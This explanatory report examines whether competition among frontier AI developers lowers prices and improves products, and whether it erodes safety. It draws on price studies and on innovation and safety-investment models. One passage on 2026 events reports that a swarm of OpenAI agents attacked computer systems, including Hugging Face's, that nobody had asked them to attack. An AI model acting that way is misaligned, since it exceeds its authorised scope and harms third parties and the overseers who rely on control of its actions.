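# Competition in Frontier AI: Benefits to Consumers and Risks to Safety

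## What is the disagreement about?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. The best known include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok). They compete for customers, investors and staff, and people disagree about how that competition affects everyone else.

Many economists and officials hold that competition protects users from high prices and poor products. A company that charges far more than its costs invites a rival to undercut it, and a company that neglects its product loses customers to one that doesn't. No regulator has to know what a fair price or a good model would be. Customers for AI do seem willing to switch. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy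 access to hundreds of models, and found that the leading model typically kept first place for only a few months. The strongest form of the argument is also about time: if competition brings useful technology sooner, then weakening it harms the people who have to wait. Anthropic's chief executive takes this argument seriously, though he wants slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived just a few years later.

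The opposing worry is that competition makes developers move faster and take less care with a danger that everyone shares. Suppose a developer would like two more months to test a new model. A rival may release its own model in that time and take some of the developer's customers, so the developer keeps to its original date and tests less. The rival reasons the same way. Both might prefer everyone to test for longer, but neither can bring that about alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, list this trade-off among the market failures that can hold back safety work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes companies that value safety but still believe that going slower would leave them behind. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared the late stages of development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions"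 (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

### Who sells what

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In the first, they train it on an enormous body of text and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In the second, they refine it for particular uses. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Few organisations can afford this. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model.

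Inference, which means running a trained model to answer a user's request, is partly a separate business from developing models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell inference directly. The big cloud platforms (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud) sell it under agreements with the developers, and specialist hosts such as Together AI and Groq also sell it. Aggregators like OpenRouter let customers switch between models and hosts through a single connection, for a fee of about 5%.

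Businesses that build AI into their own software mostly buy tokens, which are pieces of words. Their software sends text to the model through an API, an interface between programs, and they pay a set price per million tokens. Tokens the model generates cost more than tokens the customer sends, because generating text takes more computing. Private users are more likely to know subscriptions, where they pay a regular fee for a finished product such as ChatGPT that combines the company's models with a chat window, web access and filters against harmful content. Demirer and colleagues studied only API sales, so their figures describe software developers and businesses much better than subscribers.

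Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open model, then run and modify it. (People often call such models open source, though most of their developers don't release the training data and code.) The difference matters a good deal for price. Anthropic decides who may serve Claude and on what terms. Nobody has that control over an open model, and in 2025 more than 20 hosts were serving some of them. Because hosts of the same model offered the same weights, they had little to compete on except price, speed and reliability. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Yet the open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%, which suggests that many buyers valued something about closed models that benchmarks do not measure.

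Open weights also matter for safety. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot withdraw or repair those copies, as it could with a closed model, and users can strip out the safeguards.

The number of competitors depends on which part of this chain one counts. During 2025, the number of companies and groups offering models rose from 43 to 85, and the number of hosts rose from 27 to 90. Most of the newcomers worked with open models, while the number of closed-model developers stayed roughly level.

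### Markups, externalities and hazard

Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million tokens, and each additional million costs it $4 in chips and electricity. Its markup, the price minus the cost of supplying one more unit, is $6. A translation agency that would have paid up to $25 for those tokens has a consumer surplus of $15, the difference between what it was willing to pay and what it paid. If a rival enters and the price drops to $7, the markup falls to $3 and the agency's surplus rises to $18.

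So far the agency has gained only what the seller lost. But a second customer, who values the tokens at $8 and didn't buy at the old price, now buys some, which leaves both that customer and the seller better off. A markup doesn't prove abuse, because the $4 excludes the cost of training, which the developer has to earn back.

An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than the buyer and the seller. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a neighbour without her consent, the price of the system doesn't reflect the harm to her. Bengio and colleagues give this kind of harm as their example of a market failure. Externalities can also be good, as when one developer publishes a method for making models safer that its rivals can copy.

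Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, through misuse, accident or loss of control of AI. A pandemic that terrorists started with a model's help would count. Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that none has occurred yet. Think of a dam above a town. If its hazard is 1% a year, then in each year that begins with the dam still standing there is one chance in a hundred that it bursts, and the chance that it bursts at some point within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Everyone in the valley lives under the same dam, whoever neglected it. (Risk managers often use the word differently, for anything that could cause harm.)

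These terms show how both opinions can be right. Markup and consumer surplus concern buyers and sellers, while the safety claim concerns third parties. Competition could drive the markup to zero without reducing any external cost. It could even increase those costs, since lower prices also make AI more accessible to criminals. A subscriber may pay less because companies compete for her business, but she faces the same hazard as a neighbour who has never used a chatbot. Low prices are therefore not evidence that the competition is safe, though her savings are real even if it is dangerous.

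The safety claim is also weaker than it can sound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that competition need not always reduce safety, because liability (the share of the harm a company causes that it must pay for), coordination and the rewards of a reliable product can all change the outcome. The two claims do conflict over remedies. If the companies slow down together, the hazard may fall, but buyers will wait longer for better models.

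### Four kinds of competition

People in this debate use the word "competition" for at least four things, and many arguments go wrong because one person means competition on price and the other means competition in research.

Price competition is the most familiar kind, and companies that host open models come closest to the textbook case. It does not require a new model, because twenty companies can undercut one another for years on the same set of weights.

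AI companies compete on quality by offering better answers, quicker responses and fewer outages. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in every use. Programmers bought models close to the frontier, while translation and role-play mostly used far less capable ones, and overall demand was for models well below the highest capability available. Much of the competition for customers is therefore among models some way behind the frontier. Safety can also be part of quality. Amodei hopes for what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the most careful in order to attract customers and especially recruits.

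Companies also compete on the speed of research, each trying to build the next model sooner. Much of this competition happens out of public view, through internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without releasing it. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public. Amodei reports that AI now does a growing part of the work of building its own successors, so a company with more capable internal systems may extend its lead without selling anything. When arriving first brings a larger market share or a lasting lead (a first-mover advantage), this competition becomes a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) recounts how economists have modelled such races since the patent-race papers of the late 1970s.

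Last, companies compete on release date, which is when they make a model available to customers or the public. The two months of testing in the earlier example concern this kind of competition. The speed of release can differ from the speed of research, since a developer may finish a model early and hold it back for tests, or take years over a model and then rush it out.

The distinction between competition on price and competition in research matters for policy. A limit on how fast companies may train new models would still let companies that host existing models undercut each other. An agreement to fix prices would not, by itself, slow anyone's research. But research makes later products better or cheaper, so limiting it would probably delay those improvements for consumers.

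### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Calls to pause AI date back to at least 2023. Amodei thinks they made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI itself was speeding up research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

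Fortune (2026) reported that in late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On 12 September Amodei went further and called for slower gains in capability now. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, and within a week paying subscribers had sued the four companies over these statements, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

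### Who is arguing

Competition economists and enforcers tend to distrust rivals who agree to do less. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the US antitrust law that forbids competitors to restrain competition. His personal view is that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from that law while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Lina Khan, a former chair of the commission, does not trust the companies to police themselves and wants Congress to regulate them (ABC News, 2026, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*).

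This camp also takes the danger seriously. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what safety cooperation the law already allows. One argued that frontier models should be regulated in advance because developers had shown that they lacked the incentive to keep the public safe. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse but still propose a structure for safety talks.

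Safety researchers, including some who work for the competing companies, start from the danger that competition poses to everyone. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats competitive dynamics as a risk in its own right. One anonymous participant expected market forces to push firms to release models even when people inside them understood that outsized harm was probable.

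The company heads are running the race they want to slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and admits that even a responsible company speeds up the whole field when it leads. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) fully agrees that this race is real, but he does not think Anthropic should set the pace, because it is winning.

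Advocates of open models are engaged in a different dispute, over who controls the technology. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others published a letter to lawmakers in favour of open models, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reported. The signatories maintain that open weights strengthen safety and cybersecurity and speed up innovation, so they disagree with anyone who sees wider access mainly as a danger. OpenAI signed too, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, about seven weeks before Altman endorsed the call for a slowdown.

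## How much of the fall in AI prices comes from competition?

A price can fall because the seller accepts a smaller markup or because the product costs less to supply. Competition affects the markup most directly. AI prices have fallen so much since 2023 that smaller markups can explain only part of the drop, and estimates of how much they explain are unreliable.

### What entry does to a markup

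In 1838, the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published the classic model of how price depends on the number of sellers. Each seller decides how much to supply while taking its rivals' output as given, and the price settles where buyers take everything on offer. Suppose several companies sell identical AI services, each unit costs 1 to supply, and the price is P = 10 − Q, where Q is their total output. A company that sells one more unit earns a markup of 9 − Q on it but lowers the price by 1 on every unit it already sells. It stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, which happens when its own output equals 9 − Q. With n identical companies, each supplies 9/(n + 1) units, and the price is (10 + n)/(n + 1).

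| Sellers | Price | Markup | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Sellers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 7.5 | 28.1 | 11.3 |

Consumer surplus here is the area of the triangle between the demand line and the price, or Q²/2. It rises by 18 when the number of sellers goes from one to five. Half of that gain comes out of the sellers' profits, and half from sales that a single seller would not have made. The second seller lowers the price as much as the next three combined.

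The profits in the table leave out the cost of training. If each company also had to spend 3 on training, the market could support four companies, each earning 3.24 before that cost, but not five, which would earn only 2.25 each. The data that Demirer and colleagues collected roughly fit this pattern. Hosting an open model requires chips but no training run, and hosts multiplied in 2025. By December, OpenRouter had carried models from 75 open-model developers but only ten closed-model ones, none of which had arrived since April.

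New sellers cannot push the price below cost for long. In the example, even an unlimited number of sellers could only bring the price down from 5.50 to 1, a one-time 5.5-fold fall. But falling costs can keep reducing the price year after year.

The number of sellers also affects how much of a cost saving reaches buyers. If the unit cost drops from 1 to 0.10, a single seller lowers its price from 5.50 to 5.05 and keeps half the saving. Five sellers lower theirs from 2.50 to 1.75 and pass on five-sixths of the saving. So even when better technology starts a fall in price, competition can make the fall larger.

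### How far prices have fallen

Demirer and colleagues looked for the cheapest model on OpenRouter at each level of ability, which they measured with an index of eight benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The price of a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. They repeat that figure in the 2026 version of their paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which leaves out the Microsoft Azure data and relies on OpenRouter alone.

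The most recent estimate is lower. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing. Their example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the decline at 725-fold,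 which is more than 80-fold a year and well above the 13-fold average.

These rates depend heavily on which ability one measures. In an earlier estimate, with data up to early 2025, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The rates also depend on what one counts as the price. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of a token halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-tier ones, both less than a twofold fall a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared several methods using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices fell by about 10% a year when each model was followed over time, as statistical agencies do with software, and by about half each year after allowing for improvements in newer models.

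Zhu's adjusted figure depends heavily on which benchmarks he includes. When he removed those whose questions might have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the yearly rate changed by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale where the main estimate is 0.73. His figure also covers the models on the market more broadly than Roodman's, which follows the cheapest way to reach a given score and so suits a buyer who shops around constantly.

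Even so, smaller markups alone cannot explain the whole fall in prices. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its launch in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's price list. For smaller markups to account for a thousandfold fall from that price, supplying a million tokens must have already cost OpenAI less than 4 cents. Similarly, a developer that charged ten times its costs could match the 13-fold yearly fall for only about eleven months before its markup reached zero.

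### Separating competition from technical progress

Economists at MIT have tried to split the fall into its parts. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. Multiplying the two gave the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

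log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time + error

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y/(1 − Y)). It stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The key coefficient, β₂, is how fast the cost changes for a model with a given score. The main sample includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a careful buyer would ignore the rest. For those models, the cost of a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year.

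That is much slower than a thousandfold fall in two years, which works out to roughly 30-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give two reasons why their rate is lower than some earlier estimates. They count the cost of the whole test, and newer models use more tokens to answer the same question. They also leave out 2023, when prices may have dropped unusually fast because the technology was new.

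To isolate the effect of competition, they used the price of open models as a substitute for the cost of supplying AI, which closed-model developers don't publish for each model. Competition among the companies that host open models should keep that price close to the cost of the chips and electricity. If closed models get cheaper faster than open ones, the difference may come from shrinking markups. The table gives their estimates, and the last two columns are calculated from them by division and by comparing logarithms.

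| Test and sample | Yearly fall, all models | Yearly fall, open models only | Ratio | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, best-value models | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 1.2 | 9% |
| Mathematics, best-value models | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 2.5 | 37% |
| Science, every model | 3.8-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.1 | 85% |
| Mathematics, every model | 7.0-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.6 | 50% |

Gundlach and colleagues put most weight on the best-value models and conclude that technical progress did more than competition. On those models, competition would account for between a tenth and a third of the fall, or slightly more, but the share rises to half or more when the other models are included. The sampling error is also large. For the best-value models on the science test, the 90% confidence intervals for the fall are 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold for open and closed models together and 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold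 for open models alone, so there may be no difference at all. Including open models in the combined figures also probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The table therefore doesn't support a single percentage for the contribution of competition.

The estimate of the technical part is a little firmer. Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall in price for open best-value models, about 4.6-fold, by the fall in the price of computing hardware, about 30% a year. They attribute the remaining factor of roughly 3 to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and more efficient designs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the gain in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, which still leaves a factor of about 3.

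### What the split leaves out

The prices of open models are an imperfect guide to cost. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts charged surprisingly different prices for the same open model, and that differences in speed and reliability explained only some of this. At least some hosts must therefore charge well above or below an efficient rival's costs. A host's costs also include its suppliers' markups. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* notes that most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, whose chips carry a relatively high margin. If competition among chip makers reduced that margin, this method would count the reduction as technical progress in hardware.

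The gap between closed and open models may also have a technical cause. Closed-model developers keep many of their methods secret, and if they found cheaper ways to run their models before anyone else, their prices could fall faster without any change in markups. But Gundlach and colleagues see one pattern that looks more like competition. Among models scoring between 40% and 60% on the science test, closed models suddenly became much cheaper and open ones did not.

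The largest omission is the reason the technology improved. A company may look for a cheaper way to run its model because a rival has just found one. The equation counts the result as algorithmic progress, though it might have come later without the rival. But a company without rivals would also want lower costs. In the Cournot example, a single seller's profit rises from 20.3 to 24.5 when its unit cost drops from 1 to 0.10. We can't measure how much slower progress would have been with fewer companies, because there is no similar industry with fewer companies to compare. The method can therefore be used to learn something about markups, but not to work out how much of the threefold algorithmic gain came from competition.

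### Closed models compete through new versions

Price changes in individual models provide some of the clearest evidence on how rivalry affects prices. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, open models changed price in 10.5% of weeks and closed models in 0.9%. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. Gundlach and colleagues found only one closed model in their data whose token price changed.

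So a closed-model developer usually responds to a rival by releasing another model rather than cutting the price of an existing one. The new model may be a small, cheap one that matches last year's best, or a stronger one at the old price. Anthropic took the second approach with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, which it launched at almost the same price.

The most popular models on OpenRouter changed quickly. None of the top ten in December 2025 had existed that February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) each held the largest share at some point in the year. But much of this turnover came from users switching between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' leading models barely fell. Google's cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to bring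 in new use rather than take customers from existing models.

The Azure data support the same conclusion. The share of businesses that used more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to a half in mid-2025. But most of these businesses still bought more than 90% of their tokens for a single model, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that they were experimenting with the others. Such loyalty gives developers some room to keep their markups.

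Price competition, which users like, is therefore only partly separate from the race to develop models, which worries safety researchers. The two are largely separate among companies that host open models. Among closed-model developers, lower prices mostly arrive with new models, so rules that delay new models could also delay lower prices. The extent of the delay would depend on the rule. Engineers can make an existing level of ability cheaper without building anything more capable, but one common method, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so someone must have built the larger model first.

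### Do buyers spend less?

The price of a given level of AI ability fell in 2025, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed roughly flat, at about $1 per million tokens sent to a model and between $2 and $4 per million tokens it generated. Customers used the savings to buy more capable models. On the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues used, the score of the model that handled the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 that year.

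Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best models of the day on a benchmark becomes 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models are larger and "reason" for longer. When they reason, they generate a lot of intermediate text before answering, and buyers pay for that text. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on a set of visual puzzles. Zhu finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models increased their use of tokens faster than the price per token dropped.

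This can be consistent with the 13-fold fall, which Roodman also measured by the cost of reaching a result, if many buyers use a better model than the job requires. A company satisfied with GPT-4's ability can get it for very little today. If it pays more for a stronger model, it presumably expects the benefit to exceed the extra cost, so a rising bill doesn't indicate harm. This argument is less convincing for customers who never compare models, and the loyalty in the Azure data suggests that there are quite a few of them.

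Lower prices alone may not increase total spending on AI. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same open model from day to day and estimated an elasticity of −1.11, which means that a host that cuts its price by 1% sells about 1.1% more tokens and earns slightly more revenue. But much of that extra business comes from other hosts, so demand for AI as a whole must respond less to price, at least in the short run. Over several years the response could be far larger, as companies find new uses for AI and rebuild their software around it.

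The estimate also casts doubt on using open-model prices as a measure of cost. By the standard pricing rule, the most profitable markup, as a share of the price, is one divided by the elasticity. For a host whose customers responded this weakly, that would be 90% of the price. Hosts of open models are unlikely to earn that much, and customers probably respond more strongly when they have longer than a day. Still, one would not expect customers to respond so weakly to price if competition had brought prices down to cost.

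### Are prices too low or too high?

Critics of the claim that competition benefits consumers object that AI companies sell below cost with investors' money, so today's prices won't last. They also object that the newest models still carry large markups. Both objections could be right, even though they seem to contradict each other, because "cost" can mean several things.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the equipment and buildings last five years, the up-front cost averages $7.6 billion a year, more than eight times the running cost. A developer could therefore charge several times the running cost, a high markup on each additional token, and still lose money on the data centre, even before paying for any research or training.

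Demirer, Gundlach, Zhu and Roodman all worked from prices rather than companies' accounts, so their studies cannot show which developers make money on which models. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. These figures don't show whether either company makes a profit, because they leave out its heavy spending on computers.

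If investors are covering part of the cost, buyers gain for now, but prices could rise once weaker companies leave the market. In the Cournot example, going from five sellers back to two would raise the price from 2.50 to 4.00. Open models limit such increases for abilities that already exist. If a company hosting an open model goes bankrupt, another can serve the same weights, so a surviving closed-model developer could not charge much more for something an open model does equally well. It could still charge more for anything open models can't yet do.

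Open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, which gives a rough idea of how large the markups on closed models might be. If the open price were a fair measure of cost, a closed model that sells for $10 would have a markup of about $9. That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because the closed model may take more computing to run or be better in ways that benchmarks miss, and customers may pay extra for support or privacy.

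The market shares that Demirer and colleagues report suggest that buyers weigh open and closed models against each other. Their weekly data show open models' share of tokens rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, as better open models appeared, although their paper's introduction gives a figure of under 30%. The share fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a cheap and popular closed model for programmers. In that case at least, a closed-model developer won customers back partly on price.

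Developers probably can't keep a large markup on a particular ability for long. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Epoch AI expects this to push developers towards better models or better services around them. Buyers who can wait a year get most of the benefit of falling prices, while those who need the strongest model at release have few sellers to choose from.

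## Does competition make AI products better and safer for their buyers?

Better technology has lowered AI prices more than thinner markups have, so buyers have a large stake in whether competition speeds up innovation. Economists have disagreed about that for more than eighty years. Safety is a harder case, because buyers often can't tell whether a chatbot is safe, even though they can tell whether it is quick.

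### Why a monopolist may not bother

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an invention is worth less to a monopolist than to an inventor who can license it to a competitive industry. The Cournot market from the previous section, with a price of 10 − Q and a unit cost of 1, illustrates his reasoning. Suppose an invention cuts the unit cost to 0.10. A monopolist would earn 4.25 more, so it would pay up to that much for the invention. If many companies compete instead, they sell 9 units at a price of 1. An inventor could charge them a royalty of just under 0.90 a unit, which they would accept because their costs would still fall slightly. The inventor would collect about 8.10 in total.

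A monopolist gains less from a small improvement than a competitive firm would because it sells fewer units. When an invention is so large that the old method no longer limits the price, the monopolist's gain is smaller by exactly the profit it was already making, since part of its new profit only replaces the old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, mostly replaced Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer without rivals might have questioned whether the new model was worth the trouble, but Anthropic had to consider that those users could leave for OpenAI or Google.

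Arrow's result depends on assuming that only the monopolist can invent in its market and that the inventor in the competitive market can collect royalties. He also analysed cheaper ways to make an existing product, whereas a new AI model is usually a better product that sells alongside older ones. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive to innovate in that case. A monopolist that owns both products can set their prices together, while an innovator whose rival sells the old product has to expect the rival to cut its price. So Arrow's argument applies best to the part of AI progress that makes a given level of ability cheaper to run.

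### Schumpeter's defence of large profits

Twenty years before Arrow, the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter made the case for big companies with market power. He argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that a few spectacular profits draw capital into untried ventures, most of which earn little. He pointed out that about half of American corporations made no adequate profit even in the prosperous 1920s. He thought fewer investors would take the risk if competition removed the spectacular profits. Schumpeter called perfect competition "not only impossible but inferior" as a model of efficiency (quoted in Lazonick).

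He also denied that big companies suppress improvements to protect their old investments. A manager who wants the most profit will adopt any new method that promises more future income for the same outlay, whatever the old machines cost. This is a good answer to people who think companies cling to old equipment for its own sake, but it doesn't address Arrow's argument. Arrow's monopolist ignores past spending and holds back because the new product would displace future sales of the old one, and a rational manager should count those lost sales.

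Schumpeter and Arrow agree more than they seem to. Schumpeter's favourite example was the American car industry, where three companies had more than 80% of sales but would have attracted new competitors if they had failed to keep improving. Arrow assumed a monopolist who was safe from newcomers, and he regarded a temporary monopoly that newcomers could attack as closer to competition. Frontier AI resembles Schumpeter's car industry because it has few companies and the lead changes often.

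Schumpeter also observed that a new product can meet an old need far more cheaply without any listed price changing, so an industry may compete on price without appearing to. This applies to closed-model developers, which compete mainly through new versions.

### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines the two views in one model. In the model, each industry has two companies, which are either level in technology or one step apart. If one is ahead, it earns a profit and the other earns nothing. If they are level, their profit depends on how hard they compete. Each earns half of what a leader would earn if they collude fully, and nothing if they compete without restraint.

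More competition increases research in industries where companies are level, but reduces it among companies that are behind. Level companies do more research because the harder they compete, the more they gain by getting ahead, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect. A follower does less because catching up only brings it level with a rival, and fierce competition makes that position less profitable. This is called the Schumpeterian effect.

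The balance between the two depends on how much of the time companies are level, and competition affects that as well. If π is the leader's profit, h the rate at which a follower catches up by copying alone, and Δ the strength of competition (from ½ to 1), the research rates are:

level company: n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

follower: n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

The table applies these formulas to an industry in which a leader's profit is half of total sales (π = 0.5) and h = 0.3.

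| Profit of each level company, as a share of a leader's | Research by a level company | Research by a follower | Time spent level | Innovation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (full collusion) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 27.5% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 0% (no collusion) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

Innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, so the curve is called an inverted U. In this example the curve is very shallow, even though competition changes each company's research a great deal. With other values of h and π, innovation can keep rising or keep falling as competition increases.

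To test the idea, Aghion and colleagues used data on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those cited by later patents. They measured competition by profit margins, treating thinner margins as a sign of more competition. Innovation peaked in industries where companies kept about 5% of sales as profit after paying for capital, which was close to the middle of the sample. Innovation might itself affect margins, so they also used changes in competition caused by privatisation, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority, and found almost the same curve. The curve was steeper in industries where companies were technologically close, as the model predicts.

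Later work has weakened the finding. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalysed the data with different methods and again found an inverted U, but only because his model, like the original, assumed the same curve for every industry. He also doubts that patents and profit margins measure innovation and competition well. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relation between competition and innovation among American manufacturers. According to *Competition and Innovation*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, Correa (2011) found that the British curve failed robustness checks.

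If the theory is right, closely matched AI developers should do more research when competition between them increases, because each has a lot to gain from taking the lead. This is more likely if copying is easy, as it seems to be in AI, where developers learn quickly from one another's products and papers. In the model, easier copying (a higher h) keeps companies level for longer and moves the peak of the curve towards stronger competition. But the theory doesn't imply that developers will stay matched, since more competition increases the average gap between companies. It also predicts that a developer well behind the frontier will invest less if competition shrinks the reward for catching up.

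AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) puts the United States and China on the steep part of the curve because their models are so close in capability. This confuses closeness, which affects how steep the curve is, with the strength of competition, which is the curve's horizontal axis. Two equally advanced companies could collude, or compete so fiercely that more competition would slow innovation in their industry.

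None of this research distinguishes innovations that make a product safer from those that make it more powerful. Developers trying to escape competition will invest in whatever buyers reward.

### When rivals spend more on safety

Buyers reward some kinds of safety. A company whose customer-service chatbot insults people or gives wrong legal advice can lose customers or have to pay fines or compensation. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled how such costs affect spending on safety. He assumes that one AI developer, which he calls the provider, sells access to its model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers.

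The game has four stages. First, the provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer. Second, it bargains with each agency over a fee for access, and each pair splits the gain from a deal according to their bargaining power, taking the other deals as given. Third, each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for. Fourth, the agencies compete as in Cournot's model, except that their services are similar rather than identical.

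An agency's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and the rest is the cost of accidents. The agency adds k examples to the safety training and the provider adds n. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general examples help less with the agency's own work. A larger β means that accident costs fall faster as training grows.

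Safety training lowers an agency's costs, which lets it sell more and take business from the others. That business is a gain for the agency but mostly a transfer within the industry, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The table, calculated from Tsoy's formulas, shows how large the difference can be when the services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1. The figures are total safety training per agency, where 100 is the level that would maximise two agencies' combined profit.

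| Competing agencies | What each agency chooses | Best for industry profit | Best for customers and industry together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 129 | 100 | 138 |
| 5 | 103 | 54 | 95 |

With five agencies, each does almost twice as much safety training as would maximize industry profit. But each does about a fifth less than it would with a single rival, because it sells less and so gains less from lowering its cost per unit. Tsoy's finding that competing companies spend "too much" on safety therefore does not mean that more competitors make products safer. Industry profit is also a poor standard for buyers, who have no reason to object to extra spending on safety. The last column counts customers' gains from trade but leaves out any harm they suffer in accidents. Including that harm would usually raise the best level of safety training.

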